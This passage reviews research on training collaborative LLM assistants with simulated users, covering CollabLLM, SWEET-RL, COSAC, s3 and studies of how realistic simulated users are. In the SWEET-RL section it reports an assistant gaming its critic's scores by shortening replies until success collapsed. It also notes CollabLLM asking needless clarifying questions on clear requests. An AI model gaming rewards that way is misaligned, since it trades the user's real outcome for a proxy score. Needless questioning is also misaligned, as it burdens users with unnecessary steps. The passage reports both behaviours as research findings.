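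The estimate depends on how the simulated user responds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an immediate answer is right half the time. Asking first raises this to 90% if the user gives a useful answer and changes nothing if they don't, and it costs 0.2 points of the user's time. If *h* is the probability of a useful answer, asking is worth

$$0.5+0.4h-0.2=0.3+0.4h$$

which is better than answering at once only when *h* is above 50%. CollabLLM's simulated user was GPT-4o-mini, which had the target problem in its instructions and could probably answer most questions. If it always could, asking would score 0.7 and the assistant would learn to ask. A beginner might give a useful answer only 40% of the time, so asking would score 0.46 and an immediate answer 0.5. The reward measures the joint result correctly in both cases, but the assistant has learned the best response to a different partner.

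*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) instead rewards an assistant for its average rating across all turns. This can still favour the hasty answer. An assistant that asks a question rated 4 out of 10 and then writes correct code rated 9 averages 6.5, while one that writes a polished but wrong function and then corrects it, with both turns rated 7, averages 7. In the experiments, ratings from the simulated user produced better assistants than ratings from a separate judge, and required much less computation. The assistants were evaluated on WildBench, which is built from real conversations and scores replies against checklists.

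### CollabLLM in simulation and with people

Wu and colleagues compared CollabLLM with the model they started from, Llama-3.1-8B, and with the same model instructed to ask follow-up questions. The table gives results with simulated users for the version of CollabLLM they used in their headline figures and for the two comparison models.

| | Original model | Instructed to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
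| Documents: similarity to the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: interactivity rating | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Task performance improved by an average of 18.5% relative to the instructed model, but the scores rose by only 2 to 4 points. Interactivity improved far more, which is less surprising because the training reward included a rating of something very similar.

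In the document task, Wu and colleagues also trained versions with rewards for the immediate reply alone. Rewards that covered one to three turns ahead led to better documents and shorter, more interactive conversations. This compares the two kinds of reward directly, but only with simulated users.

In the human study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Wu and colleagues report 17.6% higher satisfaction with CollabLLM. People also spent 10.4% less time with it than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the instructed model, which often asked unnecessary questions. The study is good evidence that the training as a whole helped people, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from looking ahead, because nobody used an assistant trained on immediate rewards.

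CollabLLM also sometimes asked too many questions. In a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. If failing to clarify an ambiguous question is as bad as asking for clarification of a clear one, this change is an improvement only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. One participant in the human study complained that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given.

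### A critic that can see the answer

Another way to reward each turn is to train a critic, a model that scores individual replies. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2025) does this for a task in which an assistant and a simulated user write a Python function together in at most ten rounds. The assistant earns a reward only at the end, when hidden tests check the function. The simulated user, Llama-3.1-70B, can see a finished reference function and answers questions about it in natural language. The critic also sees the reference function during training, but the assistant never does.

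The critic learns from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one with a higher final reward than the other. Its training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A_t^+-\beta\sum_t A_t^-\Big)$$

where *A* is the critic's score for each reply, plus and minus mark the better and worse conversations, β is a constant and σ turns the difference into a probability. If three replies in the better conversation score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and those in the worse one total 0.2, the difference is 1. With β = 1, the critic gives the better conversation a 73% chance of being the better one.

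Swapping the first two scores would change nothing, so the critic needs many conversations, not just a single pair, to learn which reply deserved the credit. The reference function helps it recognise, for example, a question about a detail that the code depends on. The assistant generates 16 replies at each turn, and training makes a reply from the critic's top half more likely than one from the bottom half.

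| Training method, starting from Llama-3.1-8B | Functions that passed every test |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Comparing whole conversations, without a critic | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference function | 31.2% |

Without the reference function, training with the critic worked less well than training without one, so scoring every turn helps only if the scores are good. The assistant also exploited the scores when the researchers stopped dividing each one by the length of the reply. Its replies became shorter and shorter, and its success rate fell to 3.6%. In a web design task, the assistant trained with SWEET-RL matched a reference page more closely than GPT-4o did in 48.2% of comparisons, compared with 42.8% for the assistant trained without a critic.

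As with ARMS, training on rankings alone can favour the option with the lower average score when outcomes depend on chance. For example, if guessing a missing detail scores 1 in 60% of tasks and 0 in the rest, while asking about it always scores 0.8, guessing ranks higher in most tasks but averages only 0.6.

All of these comparisons used simulated users. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the finished product. Such a person could not answer every question about a function that does not yet exist.

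### Individual and team rewards

In teams of language models, researchers can also vary how much the reward depends on agreement. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, had four small models answer ten multiple-choice science questions. No human took part. The models answered in turn, and each could see the earlier answers and reasoning. Their reward was

$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{individual}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{consensus}}$$

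where the first part rewards correct individual answers and the second rewards agreement on the correct answer. The team shared a single reward at every value of α, so the experiment varied what the team earned a reward for, not who received it.

COSAC is a credit assignment method that estimates how much each model's answer changed the team's expected reward, including through its effect on later models. If the expected reward was 0.5 before the first model answered and 0.7 afterwards, that model's credit is 0.2. The strongest alternative, MA-GRPO, gives every model the same credit. The table shows the average reward during training.

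| Reward | MA-GRPO | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct consensus only (α = 0) | 0.663 | 0.721 |
| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 0.689 | 0.747 |
| Individual correctness only (α = 1) | 0.738 | 0.757 |

Each row uses a different reward, so the higher numbers in the last row don't show that rewarding individual correctness is better. COSAC's lead within a row was 0.058 when the reward counted agreement and 0.019 when it didn't. This suggests that giving each model separate credit matters more when the models depend on each other, though ten questions are too few to be confident of this.

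Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, compared rewarding the whole team with rewarding each model separately, again without human participants. Each of four models held a private number, and the team succeeded if any of them submitted the complete sorted list. Teams with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each model was rewarded only for its own correct list. The individually rewarded models increasingly waited to read the others' numbers, and many stopped sending their own. In a maze that any model could solve alone, the two rewards worked about equally well. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once.

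A person who asks for help also has private information about what they want. But the designer can't choose the person's reward, and the person normally wants the assistant to succeed. So people are more likely to leave things out because typing is tedious or they don't know what matters than because sharing would reduce their reward.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) kept the reward and the initial assistant the same and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was an ordinary language model instructed to play a user, and another was trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Two language models with access to the user's goal judged each whole conversation. In the human test, 283 people compared pairs of assistants side by side while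 writing.

| Assistant trained with | Score with role-playing user | Score with user model based on real messages | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulated user | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| User model based on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people could not detect any improvement. This resembles the gap between self-play and cross-play in Overcooked. The reward already covered the whole conversation, so rewarding the joint result was not enough when the simulated partner was unrealistic.

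CollabLLM was also trained with a role-playing user, and people did prefer it. Both studies used the same kinds of writing task but differed in their assistants, simulated users and rewards, so it is unclear why only one succeeded. Suh and colleagues found no significant gain from using larger models as role-playing users, whereas a larger user model trained on real messages produced a better assistant. The choice of simulated user mattered most in creative writing and made no significant difference in maths and coding.

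*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The same assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite and cooperative and gave more information at once. When GPT-4o simulated the user, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

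The automatic reward, which checks whether the assistant left the company's database in the expected state, also differed from participants' judgments. Participants considered 71% of the conversations with zero reward successful, and 33% of those with full reward unsuccessful or only partly successful. Known errors in the benchmark may explain some of these differences, and the participants were playing customers rather than solving their own problems. Still, a turn-level reward that perfectly predicts the automatic reward could train an assistant to act in ways its users don't consider successful.

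Simulated users trained on real messages can also be unrealistic. UserLM-8B, a model trained this way, scored 62 out of 100 for resemblance to people in the customer-service tasks. The best general-purpose model scored 76, and people compared with each other scored 93. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results of such specialised models to trouble following complex role-playing instructions. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that 24 simulated users behaved very differently from real users in writing and coding, and showed some behaviours that real users did not. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards closing the gap.

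The reward used to train a simulated user can also remove behaviour that an assistant needs to practise with. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes two such rewards, one for resembling the real user's reply and one for giving that reply a high probability. Suppose 70% of people accept a draft and 30% complain. If a simulator earns 1 point for matching the real reaction, it averages 0.7 points by always accepting and 0.58 by copying the true proportions. The simulator therefore does best by always accepting, and the assistant would never face a complaint. The probability-based reward is highest when the simulator reproduces the 70–30 split.

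Simulated users are well suited to comparing rewards, because a program can replay the same conversation thousands of times with different replies. They can also expose an assistant that fails even with a patient, well-informed user. But they can't show how often people will answer a clarifying question, or how many they will tolerate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. When the reward encourages questions, the people in that second test should include some who don't know the answers.
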